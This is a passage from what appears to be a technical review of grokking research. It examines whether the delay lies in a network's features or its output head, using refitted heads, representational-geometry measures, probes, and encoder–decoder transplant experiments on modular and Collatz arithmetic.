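The ordinary ridge refit, which had been ahead in the ReLU networks, was behind the transformer in every run. The reason lies in the targets. For a pair with right answer y, the target for answer c can be written as

(2/p) Σ_k cos(2πk(y − c)/p),

where k runs over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Ridge predictions are linear in the targets, so fitting the whole target amounts to fitting each frequency separately and adding the results with equal weight. When the transformers reached 50 percent accuracy, only 6 to 13 of the 30 to 74 frequencies could be predicted on held-out pairs. At the others, the refit mostly memorized the training answers and added errors to the held-out scores.

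Keeping only eight frequencies removed many of these errors. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the frequencies that were strongest in the features of the training pairs, so they used no held-out labels. They also filtered over the possible answers c for one pair at a time, whereas the filters that let a lookup table score 100 percent averaged over different pairs with the same sum. This refit is therefore much better evidence than the results from those filters, although it still relies on knowing that waves suit addition.

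Keeping only eight frequencies made the refit worse in the ReLU networks, where nearly all frequencies were useful. In one rerun modulo 31, it reduced the refit's lead from 2,800 to 2,400 updates. Eight frequencies were not always enough in transformers either. At p = 61, the refit levelled off near 96 percent accuracy and reached 90 percent later than the network did. Keeping 16 solved this problem, but Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose that number after seeing the results.

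The network's own logits, restricted to the same eight frequencies, were ahead by about as much as the refit. The transformer's head was therefore already using the solution at those frequencies, but memorized terms at other frequencies hid it. This does not fit a version of late readout in which the head does not use the solution until late in training.

The refit head also reached 50 percent accuracy only after the network itself had started improving. At p = 61, the networks typically reached 10 percent near update 1,800 and 50 percent near update 3,500, so a lead of 800 updates puts the refit's 50 percent near update 2,700. This is weaker evidence than the ReLU networks provide that a finished solution existed deep in the plateau.

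Unlike the other fitted heads, the one fitted by logistic regression reached 50 percent accuracy at almost the same time as the network. Logistic regression minimizes the cross-entropy on the training pairs plus a small penalty, which is close to what the network's own head was trained to do. A more likely reason for the agreement than lazy training is that the network's head adjusted as its features changed. Chou and colleagues note that a linear probe and the network have the same accuracy in lazy training, but these transformers were not lazy, since the Fourier fraction of their features rose by about 0.8 in the main runs modulo 113.

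### Refits shortly after memorization

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* reports refits much earlier in the plateau. Janati and colleagues used them as controls for refits made after a later collapse in accuracy. They studied five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, each with 128 features.

They fitted the new heads by logistic regression. For each checkpoint, they tried five penalty strengths, including zero, and used a fifth of the training pairs to choose among them. They then refitted the head on all the training pairs with the chosen strength and tested it on the held-out pairs.

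| Checkpoint | Training step | Network's held-out accuracy | Refitted head's held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0 | 0.83–0.92% | 0.04–0.23% |
| Just after memorization | 100–400 | 0.08–1.02% | 0.02–1.12% |
| After grokking | 15,800–18,000 | 99.07–100% | 99.40–100% |

Guessing would score about 0.9 percent, so most of the early refits did worse than chance. A likely reason is that pairs with a number in common, such as (2, 3) and (2, 4), have similar features early in training but never have the same answer. A head that relies on this similarity will favour wrong answers.

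The failure at initialization also fits the theory in *Why Do You Grok?*, which proves that kernel models, whose features are fixed, must train on a constant fraction of the addition table to learn it well. The proof doesn't guarantee low accuracy, because it concerns squared error, and a head can have a large squared error while still giving the right answer the highest score.

Janati and colleagues warn that low accuracy under one bounded fitting procedure does not prove the information is mathematically absent. All the heads in the table converged, so an unfinished fit does not explain the low scores. But a different method might succeed, as the restricted ridge refits in the other transformers show.

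### How the early and late refits fit together

The early checkpoints in Janati and colleagues' study came only 2 to 7 percent of the way to grokking, which began between steps 5,300 and 5,500. In the ReLU networks modulo 31, the refitted heads reached 90 percent accuracy 56 to 67 percent of the way to the point where the network itself did. So the features could lack a usable solution at the start of the plateau and contain one before it ends. Refits of the ReLU networks also failed at first, so those networks show this sequence by themselves.

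The transformers in Janati and colleagues' study are less likely to have had a long period of late readout. Janati and colleagues refitted heads with logistic regression, and in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers, heads refitted that way were barely ahead of the network. If the two sets of transformers behave alike, a head refitted between steps 400 and 5,300 would have performed poorly until the network itself began to improve. This is a guess, because the optimizers and training sets differed and Janati and colleagues refitted no heads in that interval.

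Their later checkpoints cannot show when the features changed, because they were taken more than 10,000 steps after grokking. The features may have changed further by then, as the embeddings in Truong's networks did. Finding the timing would require refitting heads at closely spaced checkpoints before and during the jump, with several penalties and fitting methods at each.

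## Tracking features and output head separately on three tasks

Chou and colleagues tracked the features throughout training on three tasks, using about 200 checkpoints per run. They relied mainly on the geometry of the features, meaning how the feature vectors for one answer lie relative to those for other answers. This led them to a two-speeds account of grokking, in which the features improve slowly from early in training, the head adapts to the training examples much sooner, and held-out accuracy rises once the features catch up.

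Their evidence that the features improve early is fairly good, but their evidence about the head is weaker because they computed it from the features alone.

### Three tasks, six settings

The first task is addition modulo 113, restricted to pairs in which a is larger than b. This leaves 6,328 pairs, and no pair appears in both orders. The second task is to compose two permutations of five objects, which means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as two rearrangements in a row. The 120 permutations give 14,400 pairs. In the third task, sparse parity, the input is a row of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The three positions never change, but the network has to discover them from examples.

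Chou and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a one-block transformer on each task, with three random seeds each. For every setting, they also trained a control that learns without grokking. They removed the delay by using smaller initial weights in the head, more training data, or both. In the table, β multiplies the head's initial weights.

| Setting | Training examples, grokking run | Training examples, control | β, grokking run | β, control |
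|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, MLP | 3,164 | 3,797 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Addition, transformer | 3,797 | 3,797 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Permutations, MLP | 6,000 | 10,800 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Permutations, transformer | 5,760 | 10,800 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Parity, MLP | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Parity, transformer | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |

The parity transformer grokked clearly with only one of its three seeds, so averages for that setting need some caution.

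### Critical dimension

The main measure of feature quality is the critical dimension. It captures how few random directions are enough to keep the answers apart:

1. Take the features of the training examples, or of the held-out examples, and group them by their right answer.
2. Pick two answers and a random sample of 30 feature vectors for each.
3. Project these vectors onto a random subspace with n dimensions, and check whether a flat boundary through the origin still separates the two groups.
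4. Repeat with other projections and other pairs of answers to estimate p(n), the probability of separation.
5. Add up 1 − p(n) over all n.

The result is usually close to the critical dimension, which *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) defines as the smallest n at which separation succeeds half the time. Lower values are better. The value is about 30 for 60 vectors with no structure, and it would be about 1 if all the vectors for each answer coincided.

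Chou and colleagues use a faster formula that avoids the projections. They draw a random vector t with normally distributed entries and find the nearest vector v that separates the two groups. The critical dimension is the average of ‖v − t‖² over many draws. These distances are small when most random vectors already nearly separate the groups.

Testing whether two groups are separable would be uninformative here, because the addition and permutation networks have 256 features, far more than are needed to separate 60 vectors.

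### Why the best direction is not the whole story

Chou and colleagues illustrate the measure with two elliptical clouds of points in a plane, centred at (μ, 0) and (−μ, 0), each with a horizontal standard deviation σ₁ and a vertical standard deviation σ₂. The best boundary is the vertical axis, which classifies a share Φ(μ/σ₁) of the points correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share does not depend on σ₂.

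Suppose instead that a classifier sees only the points' positions along a line at angle θ to the horizontal. Its best accuracy is then

Φ( μ|cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) ),

which does depend on the vertical spread. With μ = 2 and σ₁ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Vertical spread σ₂ | θ = 0° (best) | θ = 45° | θ = 80° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 97.5% | 90.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 63.6% |
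| 5 | 97.7% | 65.3% | 52.8% |

A classifier can use almost any direction when the clouds are flat, but has to find the right one among many bad ones when they are tall. Chou and colleagues argue that the average case matters because a real head has to learn a direction from a finite training set, without being given the best one in advance.

They also checked that the measure responds to feature learning by training two-layer networks with a fixed random head at five levels of richness. The critical dimension ranked all five levels correctly throughout training, while test accuracy was nearly the same across them.

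The example also shows that the critical dimension can fall without any new solution becoming readable. Dividing the second coordinate by 25 turns the tall clouds in the last row into the flat ones in the first, but this is only a change of basis. A fall still matters for training, because a head that learns by gradient descent finds a direction faster when there is less noise around it.

The measure has another limit on held-out data, because its first step groups those examples by their correct answers. It shows whether the groups separate from one another, but a boundary learned from the training examples might lie elsewhere. In the terms used for "already present" solutions, a low held-out value is a trace that an analyst with the answers can see, which is less than a refitted head would show.

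### The features improve before accuracy does

Chou and colleagues divided each run into four phases. The boundaries are the points where training accuracy reaches 99 percent, where held-out accuracy begins to rise, and where that rise is nearly complete. For addition and permutations, they counted the rise as beginning when held-out accuracy reached 5 percent of its highest value. For parity, where guessing already gives 50 percent, they counted it from 60 percent accuracy.

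Roughly 20 to 80 percent of the total fall in critical dimension on training data came before held-out accuracy rose, depending on the setting. On held-out data, the share was roughly 5 to 50 percent. In the MLP trained on permutations, the critical dimension fell gradually through all four phases. Under a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich theory, it should have stayed near its initial value until held-out accuracy began to rise, then dropped sharply.

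These percentages are measured from the start of training, so they include changes that happened while the network was still memorizing. If the held-out critical dimension fell from 30 to 20 during memorization, stayed at 20 for the whole plateau, and fell to 10 during the jump, half of the fall would precede the jump even though nothing improved during the plateau. The gradual curve in the permutation MLP rules this out for that network, but the percentages alone do not rule it out for the others.

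The result also depends on when the run ends. Truong found that embeddings can keep compressing long after accuracy has jumped. If the critical dimension also keeps falling after the jump, a longer run has a larger total fall, and a smaller share of it comes before the jump.

The range on held-out data is also very wide. "Gradual improvement" is a fair description at 50 percent, but at 5 percent nearly all the improvement came during or after the jump, which looks much more like the abrupt change that Chou and colleagues argue against. Their results are good evidence that features change somewhat before grokking, but weaker evidence that most of the useful change happens then.

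The features improved partly because the vectors for each answer became less scattered. In both architectures, training reduced two measures of this scatter. One is the radius, which *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes as a noise-to-signal ratio. The other is the effective number of dimensions in which the vectors for one answer vary. The centres of the different answers' vectors came to point in more similar directions in MLPs, which makes the answers harder to separate, and in less similar directions in transformers. So two networks can show the same delayed jump even though their features improve in different ways.

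### Alignment between the last-layer kernel and the labels

For the head, Chou and colleagues used a different measure. The last-layer kernel is the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the head's own weights. For two examples it is the dot product of their features:

K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

They compared the table of these dot products with a second table that has a 1 wherever two examples have the same right answer and a 0 elsewhere. After removing the row and column means from both tables, they multiplied matching entries, added up the results and divided by the product of the two tables' norms. The resulting alignment is 1 if the tables match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It is high when examples with the same answer have similar features.

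High alignment means that a new head would start learning quickly. When a head is trained from zero on frozen features with squared loss, K determines how fast the error on the examples shrinks. If the features average to zero and all answers are equally common, the loss initially falls at a speed proportional to the numerator of the alignment formula.

Chou and colleagues computed the alignment separately on training and held-out examples, and tracked the gap between the two. In the permutation MLP, this gap was large before grokking, peaked around when the network finished fitting its training data, and then shrank towards zero. In most settings, the average gap was largest during the plateau. The controls had much smaller gaps. Chou and colleagues conclude that the head's learning is biased towards the training examples before grokking.

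### Can the alignment show a bias of the head?

The formula does not include the head's weights W, so two networks with the same features have identical alignments even if one head has memorized the training answers and the other generalizes. The gap therefore cannot show what a particular head has learned.

Nor does it show where training will push the head. When the head learns from a training example x with error e, the logits of a held-out example x′ change by

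−η e φ(x)·φ(x′),

where η is the learning rate. This depends on the dot product between a training example and a held-out one. The training alignment uses only dot products between training examples, and the held-out alignment uses only those between held-out examples. The held-out value thus describes how quickly a head would learn if someone trained it on the held-out answers.

In an invented example, a network has one feature and two possible answers, A and B. The feature is +1 for A and −1 for B in the training examples, and these signs are reversed in the held-out examples. Both alignments are 1, so there is no gap, but a head that learns from the training examples gets every held-out answer wrong.

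Features can also be useful when alignment is low. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, two classes have their centres at 0.1 and −0.1 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a second axis adds noise with a variance of 10. The alignment is close to zero because the noise dominates the dot products, but the best linear classifier still gets about 84 percent of cases right.

The gap shows that training examples with the same answer have more similar features than held-out examples with the same answer. This bias in the features agrees with the refits in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, where new heads scored near or below chance just after memorization, about when the gap peaks. Read this way, the result supports the feature-change explanation and provides little evidence about a separate fault in the head.

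Differences in training setup complicate the comparison with the controls. Five of the six controls had more training data, which should make training and held-out features more alike whether or not the network groks. The addition transformer is the best comparison, because both versions had 3,797 training examples and the same weight decay. They differed in β and in the learning rate, which Chou and colleagues divided by β. Under Kumar and colleagues' theory, a smaller β makes training richer, so this control probably also learned useful features faster, which would explain its smaller gap without any role for the output head.

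### The linear probe and four warning signs

A linear probe tests the output head more directly by fitting a new head to the network's features. Chou and colleagues trained theirs with cross-entropy loss for 200 passes over the training data and compared its accuracy with the network's. However, their argument about the three grokking tasks relies on the critical dimension and the alignment, and does not establish whether a new head could have generalized well into the plateau.

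The fit was also short, at 200 steps. With their optimizer and learning rate, each weight can move by at most about 0.001 per step, or 0.2 in total. They chose a high weight decay to discourage memorization, but it shrinks the weights by only about 18 percent over the whole fit. A probe that fails under these limits may just need more steps, particularly if the features are small.

The fitting method also matters, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found in one-block transformers. In two-block transformers, their ridge refits again trailed the network, by a median of about 500 updates.

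Chou and colleagues combine the probe with their other measures into four diagnostic signatures. They use these to flag training runs that generalize late or unevenly because of an unusual training recipe.

| Signature | What the measurements look like |
|---|---|
| Readout overfit | The gap between training and held-out accuracy is much larger for the network than for the probe |
| Representation degradation | Probe accuracy falls while the critical dimension rises |
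| Sub-optimal readout | The probe is much more accurate than the network |
| Spurious alignment | The features align better with a misleading signal, such as wrong labels, than with the true labels |

The first two signatures appeared in a run on handwritten digits, and the last three appeared in an image classifier trained with some wrong labels. The classifier's test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. With clean labels, neither double descent nor the signatures appeared.

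The late-readout explanation predicts a sub-optimal readout during a plateau. Chou and colleagues treat such a readout as a symptom of a bad training recipe, so they could classify a network that grokked through its output head as "spurious". That label reflects their judgment of the recipe, not whether the delay is real.

Readout overfit is harder to interpret. Suppose a network gets 100 percent of training examples and 1 percent of held-out examples right, while a briefly trained probe gets 30 percent and 1 percent. The gap between training and held-out accuracy is 99 points for the network and 29 for the probe. The probe is no better on held-out examples; its gap is smaller because it fitted the training data badly. Readout overfit is evidence against the network's own head only when the probe's held-out accuracy is also higher.

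Chou and colleagues also froze the networks trained on addition and fitted probes for subtraction, a − b modulo 113. Late in training, probes on the features of networks that had grokked were more accurate on new subtraction pairs than probes on the controls' features. A probe can therefore recover information from the features that the network's own head doesn't need for addition.

### Correlation, and the line at the last layer

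All of these measurements are observational. Chou and colleagues compared checkpoints and training recipes but did not change the features alone and measure the effect on the delay. Better geometry might cause the jump, or both might follow from something else, such as weight decay gradually removing memorized structure.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, makes the same objection and adds timing evidence from transformers trained on addition modulo 97. Howe compared the similarity of features between held-out examples with the same answer and those with different answers. In networks trained with an extra loss that rewards clustering training examples by answer, held-out examples also clustered by answer thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. This supports the order in the two-speeds account, but the extra loss may have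 produced the early clusters. Kazanskii directly altered the geometry of internal representations and found that the grokking delay changed. This is better evidence of causation than any sequence of checkpoints, although Kazanskii leaves the mechanism open.

Features and head are hard to separate in the permutation MLP, the main worked example for both the critical dimension and the alignment gap, because its output head reuses the weights of the input embedding. Every update to the head also changes how the network represents its inputs, so the two parts cannot learn at separate speeds in the ordinary sense. The addition networks are a fairer test because they use separate weights for the two.

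Even in the addition MLP, the features come from the embeddings and two hidden layers. The first hidden layer may already have contained what was needed during the plateau, with the second learning to use it only later. This would count as slow feature learning when measured at the last layer, although within the network it would be a late readout of an earlier layer. Chou and colleagues suggest analyzing intermediate layers as a next step. Fitting heads to each layer at the same checkpoints could locate the delay, provided that the same refit was also done for each layer of an untrained network.

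## Collatz arithmetic: a readout explanation proposed and then revised

Chou and colleagues could not rule out that an early layer holds a solution that later layers are slow to use. Gomezjurado Gonzalez argued for this kind of delay in transformers that learn one step of Collatz arithmetic. In the April 2026 version of her study, she concluded that the first half of the network learns the relevant arithmetic within about 2,000 training steps, and that the second half takes far longer to use it. Her October 2026 revision adds controls that undermine much of this argument. A probe can read the same arithmetic from an untrained network, and the first half of the trained network was still improving well after step 50,000.

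### One Collatz step in base 8

The Collatz map sends an even number n to n/2 and an odd number n to 3n + 1. The network reads the digits of n in a chosen base and has to produce the digits of the result. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

In base 8, 156 is written as 234, because 156 = 2 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 4. The last digit is even, so the number is even and the answer is half of it, 78, or 116 in base 8. Each digit of the answer is half the input digit, rounded down, plus 4 if the digit to its left is odd. The 4 becomes 2 + 4 = 6 because the digit to its left is 3, and the 3 and the 2 each become 1.

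The next number, 157, is odd and is written 235 in base 8. Its successor is 472, or 730 in base 8. From the right, 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, so the last digit is 0 and the carry is 2. Then 3 × 3 + 2 = 11, so the middle digit is 3 and the carry is 1. Finally, 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, so the first digit is 7.

The last digit is enough to tell whether a number is even or odd. The rest of the computation can be harder, because a carry can run the whole length of a number. In base 8, 251 maps to 774 but 253 maps to 1002, so changing the last digit of the input changes the first digit of the answer.

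### A readout with six layers

The network is an encoder–decoder transformer with six layers in each half. The encoder turns the input digits into vectors of 256 numbers, one vector per position. The decoder outputs the answer one digit at a time, using attention to read the encoder's vectors.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez uses "readout" to mean this whole decoder. Its layer sizes imply about 6.3 million weights, while a linear head that maps 256 features to scores for eight digits and three special symbols needs only 2,816. Nearly all of the decoder therefore belongs to φ, and a delay in its inner layers would count as a feature change at the last layer. Her experiments test whether the encoder is ready long before the decoder, which the refits of a linear head do not test.

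### The first version: parity early, answers late

At step 2,000, a linear probe on the encoder's vectors, averaged over all positions, could tell even inputs from odd ones with 99.7 percent accuracy, while the network answered only about 38 percent of held-out inputs correctly. Probes for the remainders modulo 4 and 8 also exceeded 99 percent from that step on. A probe for the next binary digit, which separates remainders modulo 16, started at 67.6 percent and peaked near 96 percent around step 130,000. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took this as a sign that the encoder learns remainders from coarse to fine.

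Parity determines only which of the two formulas applies, so an encoder could represent it perfectly and still provide nothing that helps with the carries. Gomezjurado Gonzalez therefore also combined encoders and decoders from different stages of training.

| Condition | Encoder | Decoder | Result in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Starts random and learns | Starts random and learns | 70% accuracy at step 66,000, 86.1% at the end |
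| Encoder transplant | From a finished network, frozen | Starts random and learns | 70% accuracy at step 24,000 |
| Decoder transplant | Starts random and learns | From a finished network, frozen | Accuracy stalls or declines |
| Decoder rewinding | From a finished network, frozen | Goes back to its state at step 2,000, then learns | 97.6% accuracy at the end |

The network reached 70 percent accuracy 2.75 times sooner with the transplanted encoder. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concluded that the encoder learns quickly and that the decoder is the main bottleneck.

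### A finished encoder says little about the plateau

Her conclusion depends on the encoder already being good during the plateau, but both successful interventions used an encoder from the end of training, after it had trained through the plateau and the rise in accuracy. The decoders learned quickly from it, which shows that the finished features are useful but doesn't show when the network acquired them.

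The speedup counts somewhat against the readout explanation. If the encoder was ready by step 2,000, the decoder in joint training had a good encoder for nearly the whole run, yet it didn't reach 70 percent until step 66,000. A fresh decoder trained on the finished encoder should then need about as long, but it needed only 24,000 steps. This suggests that the finished encoder supplied something the early one lacked. Alternatively, a frozen encoder may be easier to learn from because it doesn't keep changing. Training a fresh decoder on an encoder frozen at step 2,000 would separate these possibilities, because that encoder would be fixed but have had little training.

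Other work also gives reason not to infer a network's earlier state from its final one. Truong compared two multilayer networks trained on modular arithmetic under slightly different limits on the size of their weights. When their test accuracy rose, their embeddings had nearly the same effective rank, about 46 and 48. After much more training, the ranks had diverged to about 42 and 12.

Decoder transplants are no easier to interpret. A trained decoder is adapted to receiving the encoder's information in a particular form, and a new encoder has to learn that form through gradients that pass through six frozen layers. The new encoder's failure to do so doesn't show that the decoder was the harder part to learn or that it contained nothing reusable.

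### The other two seeds

Gomezjurado Gonzalez repeated the main conditions with two other random seeds for the training data. The table gives accuracy after about 200,000 steps.

| Training data | Joint training | Finished encoder with rewound decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 86.1% | 97.6% |
| Seed 10 | 94.4% | 62.0% |
| Seed 11 | 96.4% | 95.9% |

The rewound decoder's advantage in the main run disappears with the two extra seeds. Averaged over all three runs, joint training reaches 92.3 percent and the rewound decoder 85.2 percent. Fresh decoders on finished encoders also ended behind joint training on those two seeds, at 54.4 and 93.6 percent. The transplants made fast early progress with every seed, so the evidence for a speedup is better than the evidence for higher final accuracy.

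She also varied the decoder's depth while keeping the encoder at six layers. A one-layer decoder reached 80 percent accuracy on odd inputs at step 44,000, and a four-layer decoder reached it at step 102,000. The four-layer decoder finished higher, at 93.6 percent against 92.4 percent, while the two-layer and six-layer decoders stayed below 90 percent for all 500,000 steps. The decoder clearly affects the delay, but this experiment can't isolate how fast the decoder itself learns. All the encoder's gradients pass through the decoder, so a shallow decoder may also help the encoder learn faster.

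### Removing the parity direction

A probe can find information that the rest of the network does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing a property from the internal states and measuring how much the network's behaviour changes. It found that in the language model BERT, a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for the task.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez did a simple version of this with parity. The parity probe's weights define a direction u of length 1, and she replaced each encoder vector h with

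h − (h · u)u,

which has no component along u. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), for example, the dot product is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6). The decoder then worked from the altered vectors without further training.

Accuracy fell by up to 8.2 percentage points, at step 18,000. The drop was only 0.3 points by step 22,000 and negligible at the end of training. The decoder therefore used this direction for a while during the plateau, which a probe alone could not have established. Still, 8.2 points is a modest drop, given that parity decides which formula applies. Parity information may have remained in other directions, or the network may still have got so few odd inputs right that treating every number as even would have barely lowered accuracy.

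In an expanded version of the study, which still defended the readout explanation, she removed larger sets of directions from a network near the end of training. Removing the directions for the remainders modulo 2, 4, 8 or 16 lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, although probes could read all four remainders almost perfectly beforehand. Removing the directions for the input's magnitude lowered accuracy by 14.1 points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.5. So the finished decoder depended most on magnitude, rather than on the property that had made the encoder look ready at step 2,000.

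The expanded version also reports a sudden change in how the decoder attends to the encoder's output. In one run, a single attention head accounted for 89 percent of its layer's attention to the last input digit at step 66,000, but only 21 percent at step 70,000. Two of three further runs also had a dominant head during the plateau, though in different layers. This is some evidence of a late change in the decoder. But attention also depends on the encoder's vectors, so a change in the encoder could have caused or contributed to the shift in attention.

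### What an untrained encoder and the raw digits contain

In the revised version, Gomezjurado Gonzalez fitted the same probes to an encoder with random weights and to the input digits. In both cases, the probes predicted the low-order remainders perfectly. High probe accuracy at step 2,000 therefore doesn't show that the encoder had learned anything about these remainders during training.

This is because the last digit in base 8 is the remainder modulo 8, which also determines the remainders modulo 4 and 2. The remainder modulo 16 needs one more binary digit, which is the parity of the second-to-last digit. So even the probe whose accuracy rose slowly was testing for information that can be read directly from the input digits. Training may have moved this information to where a probe on averaged vectors could detect it, but the encoder did not have to compute it.

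Random layers mix the digits without necessarily destroying them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in language models. On each layer of BERT, a probe for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the same probe on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model. Comparing a probe with random guessing doesn't separate what the network computes from what is already in its input. The useful measure is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on a random one.

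Hewitt and Liang used random labels as a different control, which detects probes powerful enough to memorize their labels. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's probes scored at chance on such labels, so they weren't simply memorizing, yet they did as well on a random encoder as on a trained one. The random-label control can't detect when a property is so easy to decode that a probe doesn't need a trained encoder.

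One experiment in the expanded version now looks like a warning about probe evidence. Gomezjurado Gonzalez fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model, on Collatz steps in base 8. Before the first update, probes already recovered the answer's remainder modulo 8 with at least 98 percent accuracy, while the model got no answers right. She presented this as the same gap between knowledge and behaviour in a larger model. But the model had not yet trained on the task, so the probes must have relied on its general representation of digits. The answer's remainder modulo 8 depends only on the input's remainder modulo 16, so a probe needs to distinguish just 16 cases.

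The leading digit of the answer did separate the encoders. Probes predicted it with 99.5 percent accuracy from a trained encoder and 85.2 percent from a random one. This digit is a better test because it can depend on a carry that starts at the other end of the number. The random encoder still does well, presumably because the first input digits usually determine the first output digit. A probe accuracy of 90 percent would therefore be only about 5 points above the random encoder's, though it would look impressive without that comparison.

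### A decoder large enough to do the work itself

Transplant experiments need the same control, a random encoder. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained new decoders on frozen encoders for another arithmetic task. With 1,000 training integers, a trained encoder worked much better than a random one, but with 50,000 both led to the same final accuracy.

A random encoder hasn't learned any arithmetic, so with 50,000 integers the decoder must have learned the whole computation from a scrambled version of the digits. High accuracy after a transplant therefore doesn't show that the encoder contained a solution. With few integers, the decoder can't learn the computation by itself, and differences between encoders show up in the accuracy.

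Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had found this pattern in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained classifiers to label each word's part of speech from the internal states of frozen networks. An LSTM with random weights came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one when the classifiers had all the labelled data. With 1 percent of the data, it scored below every trained network and below a rule that gives each word its most common label.

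Their explanation was that a classifier with enough examples can memorize which combinations of neighbouring words go with which label. Random LSTMs preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained network did. If trained on enough integers, a six-layer decoder might similarly benefit from an encoder that only preserves the digits.

A badly matched encoder can also seriously hinder a decoder's learning. In the first version, Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained a fresh Collatz decoder on an encoder that had been trained to find greatest common divisors. Accuracy reached only 9.5 percent after 178,000 steps, compared with 86.1 percent for joint training. The decoder's size alone was therefore not enough to ensure success.

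### Encoders taken from the plateau

The revised version adds the transplant needed to test the original argument. Gomezjurado Gonzalez saved the encoder at six points in one training run and trained a fresh decoder on each.

| Step at which the encoder was saved | Accuracy with a fresh decoder |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30.3% |
| 10,000 | 32.8% |
| 50,000 | 59.6% |
| 100,000 | 82.1% |
| 200,000 | 92.9% |
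| 500,000 | 93.5% |

A fresh decoder reached 30.3 percent with the encoder from step 2,000, less than a third of its result with the final encoder, so the early encoder did not yet provide everything the decoder needed. Parity was already perfectly readable at that point, so something else was missing. Most of the improvement came between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The six results come from a single seed. In the first version, two transplants that differed only in the seed for their training data ended 39 percentage points apart, so the difference between 30.3 and 32.8 percent may be noise. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole series, though, because the scores rise by 63 points in total, and six unrelated scores would come out in ascending order only once in 720 times.

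A rough comparison suggests that the encoder accounts for much of the delay. Linear interpolation between the results for steps 50,000 and 100,000 gives an encoder good enough for 70 percent accuracy around step 73,000. Joint training in the first version reached 70 percent at step 66,000. If the two runs are comparable, the encoder became good enough at about the same time as the whole network, so the decoder is unlikely to have added a long delay. However, the training data may have differed. Measuring the network's own accuracy at the same six checkpoints would give a proper comparison. Training a decoder on the encoder from step 0 would show how much of the 30.3 percent required any encoder training.

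As with a failed refit of a linear head, different settings or longer training might have raised the low scores. But the decoder has millions of weights and can combine information in ways a linear head can't, so its failure is stronger evidence that the early encoder was hard to use.

A decoder can still generalize late on a fixed encoder. In the expanded version, Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze a finished encoder and trained new decoders to apply the Collatz map twice. The decoders' accuracy again stayed low before rising, although the delay was shorter. The encoder did not change, so it could not have caused this rise. But the decoders had to learn a new computation, so the result doesn't measure how long the original decoder lagged behind its encoder.

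### How many integers the networks trained on

The versions describe the training data differently, and the first is also inconsistent with itself. In its description of the data, each training step draws 1,000 new samples from the integers 1 to 10,000, with 5,000 integers held out for testing. If those 5,000 are all different, 5,000 remain for training, and nearly all of them would appear within about 50 steps. Elsewhere, the first version describes a base-2 network that memorizes "its 1,000 training examples", which implies a small fixed set. It also gives a standard batch size of 512, which matches neither description.

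In the revised version, the long delay appears only when the number of different training integers is small. If the 50,000 integers in the frozen-encoder experiment are all different, they cannot fit between 1 and 10,000, so the range must also have grown.

It is unclear whether the first version's networks trained on 1,000 fixed integers or kept drawing from 5,000, and this matters for the original claim. A network trained on 1,000 fixed integers can memorize them long before it generalizes. One that keeps drawing from 5,000 has five times as many different examples, and may show a much shorter delay or none. Without knowing which method was used, one can't compare the first networks' timing with the revised runs in detail, or be sure that their slow rise in accuracy was grokking in the usual sense, which requires a network to fit its training set first. At 38 percent accuracy, which is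 far above guessing for answers of several digits, these networks had also already generalized in part.

A network with middling overall accuracy can be nearly perfect on some kinds of input and fail on others. In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), Charton and Narayanan trained transformers to compute many Collatz steps at once. The networks learned one class of inputs after another, each class made up of numbers with the same remainder modulo a power of 2. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the classes they had learned and below 1 percent on all others. Gomezjurado Gonzalez produced a similar split by removing odd numbers with long carry chains from the training data. Accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent on even inputs but levelled off at 38.3 percent on odd ones. If an ordinary network has a similar split during its plateau, its middling accuracy may mean that it has not yet learned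 the harder computation, rather than that its decoder can use only part of what the encoder contains.

### Why the base changes the amount of data needed

The revised version replaces the readout explanation with one about carries. In some bases, the carry from each position depends only on the current digit, so each digit of the answer depends on only a few neighbouring digits of the input. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that transformers need several times fewer training integers in these bases, and she had predicted the order of the bases before training.

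Divisibility by 2 and 3 determines which bases have this property. When n is odd, the network must triple each digit and add an incoming carry of at most 2. In base 6, three times a digit is always 0 or 3 more than a multiple of 6, so adding at most 2 never reaches the next multiple, and the outgoing carry depends only on the digit. In base 8, a digit of 5 gives 15, which carries 1 if the incoming carry is 0 but 2 if it is 1. When n is halved in an even base, the amount passed to the right depends only on whether the current digit is odd, while in an odd base it can depend on every digit to the left. Both operations are therefore local when the base is divisible by 6.

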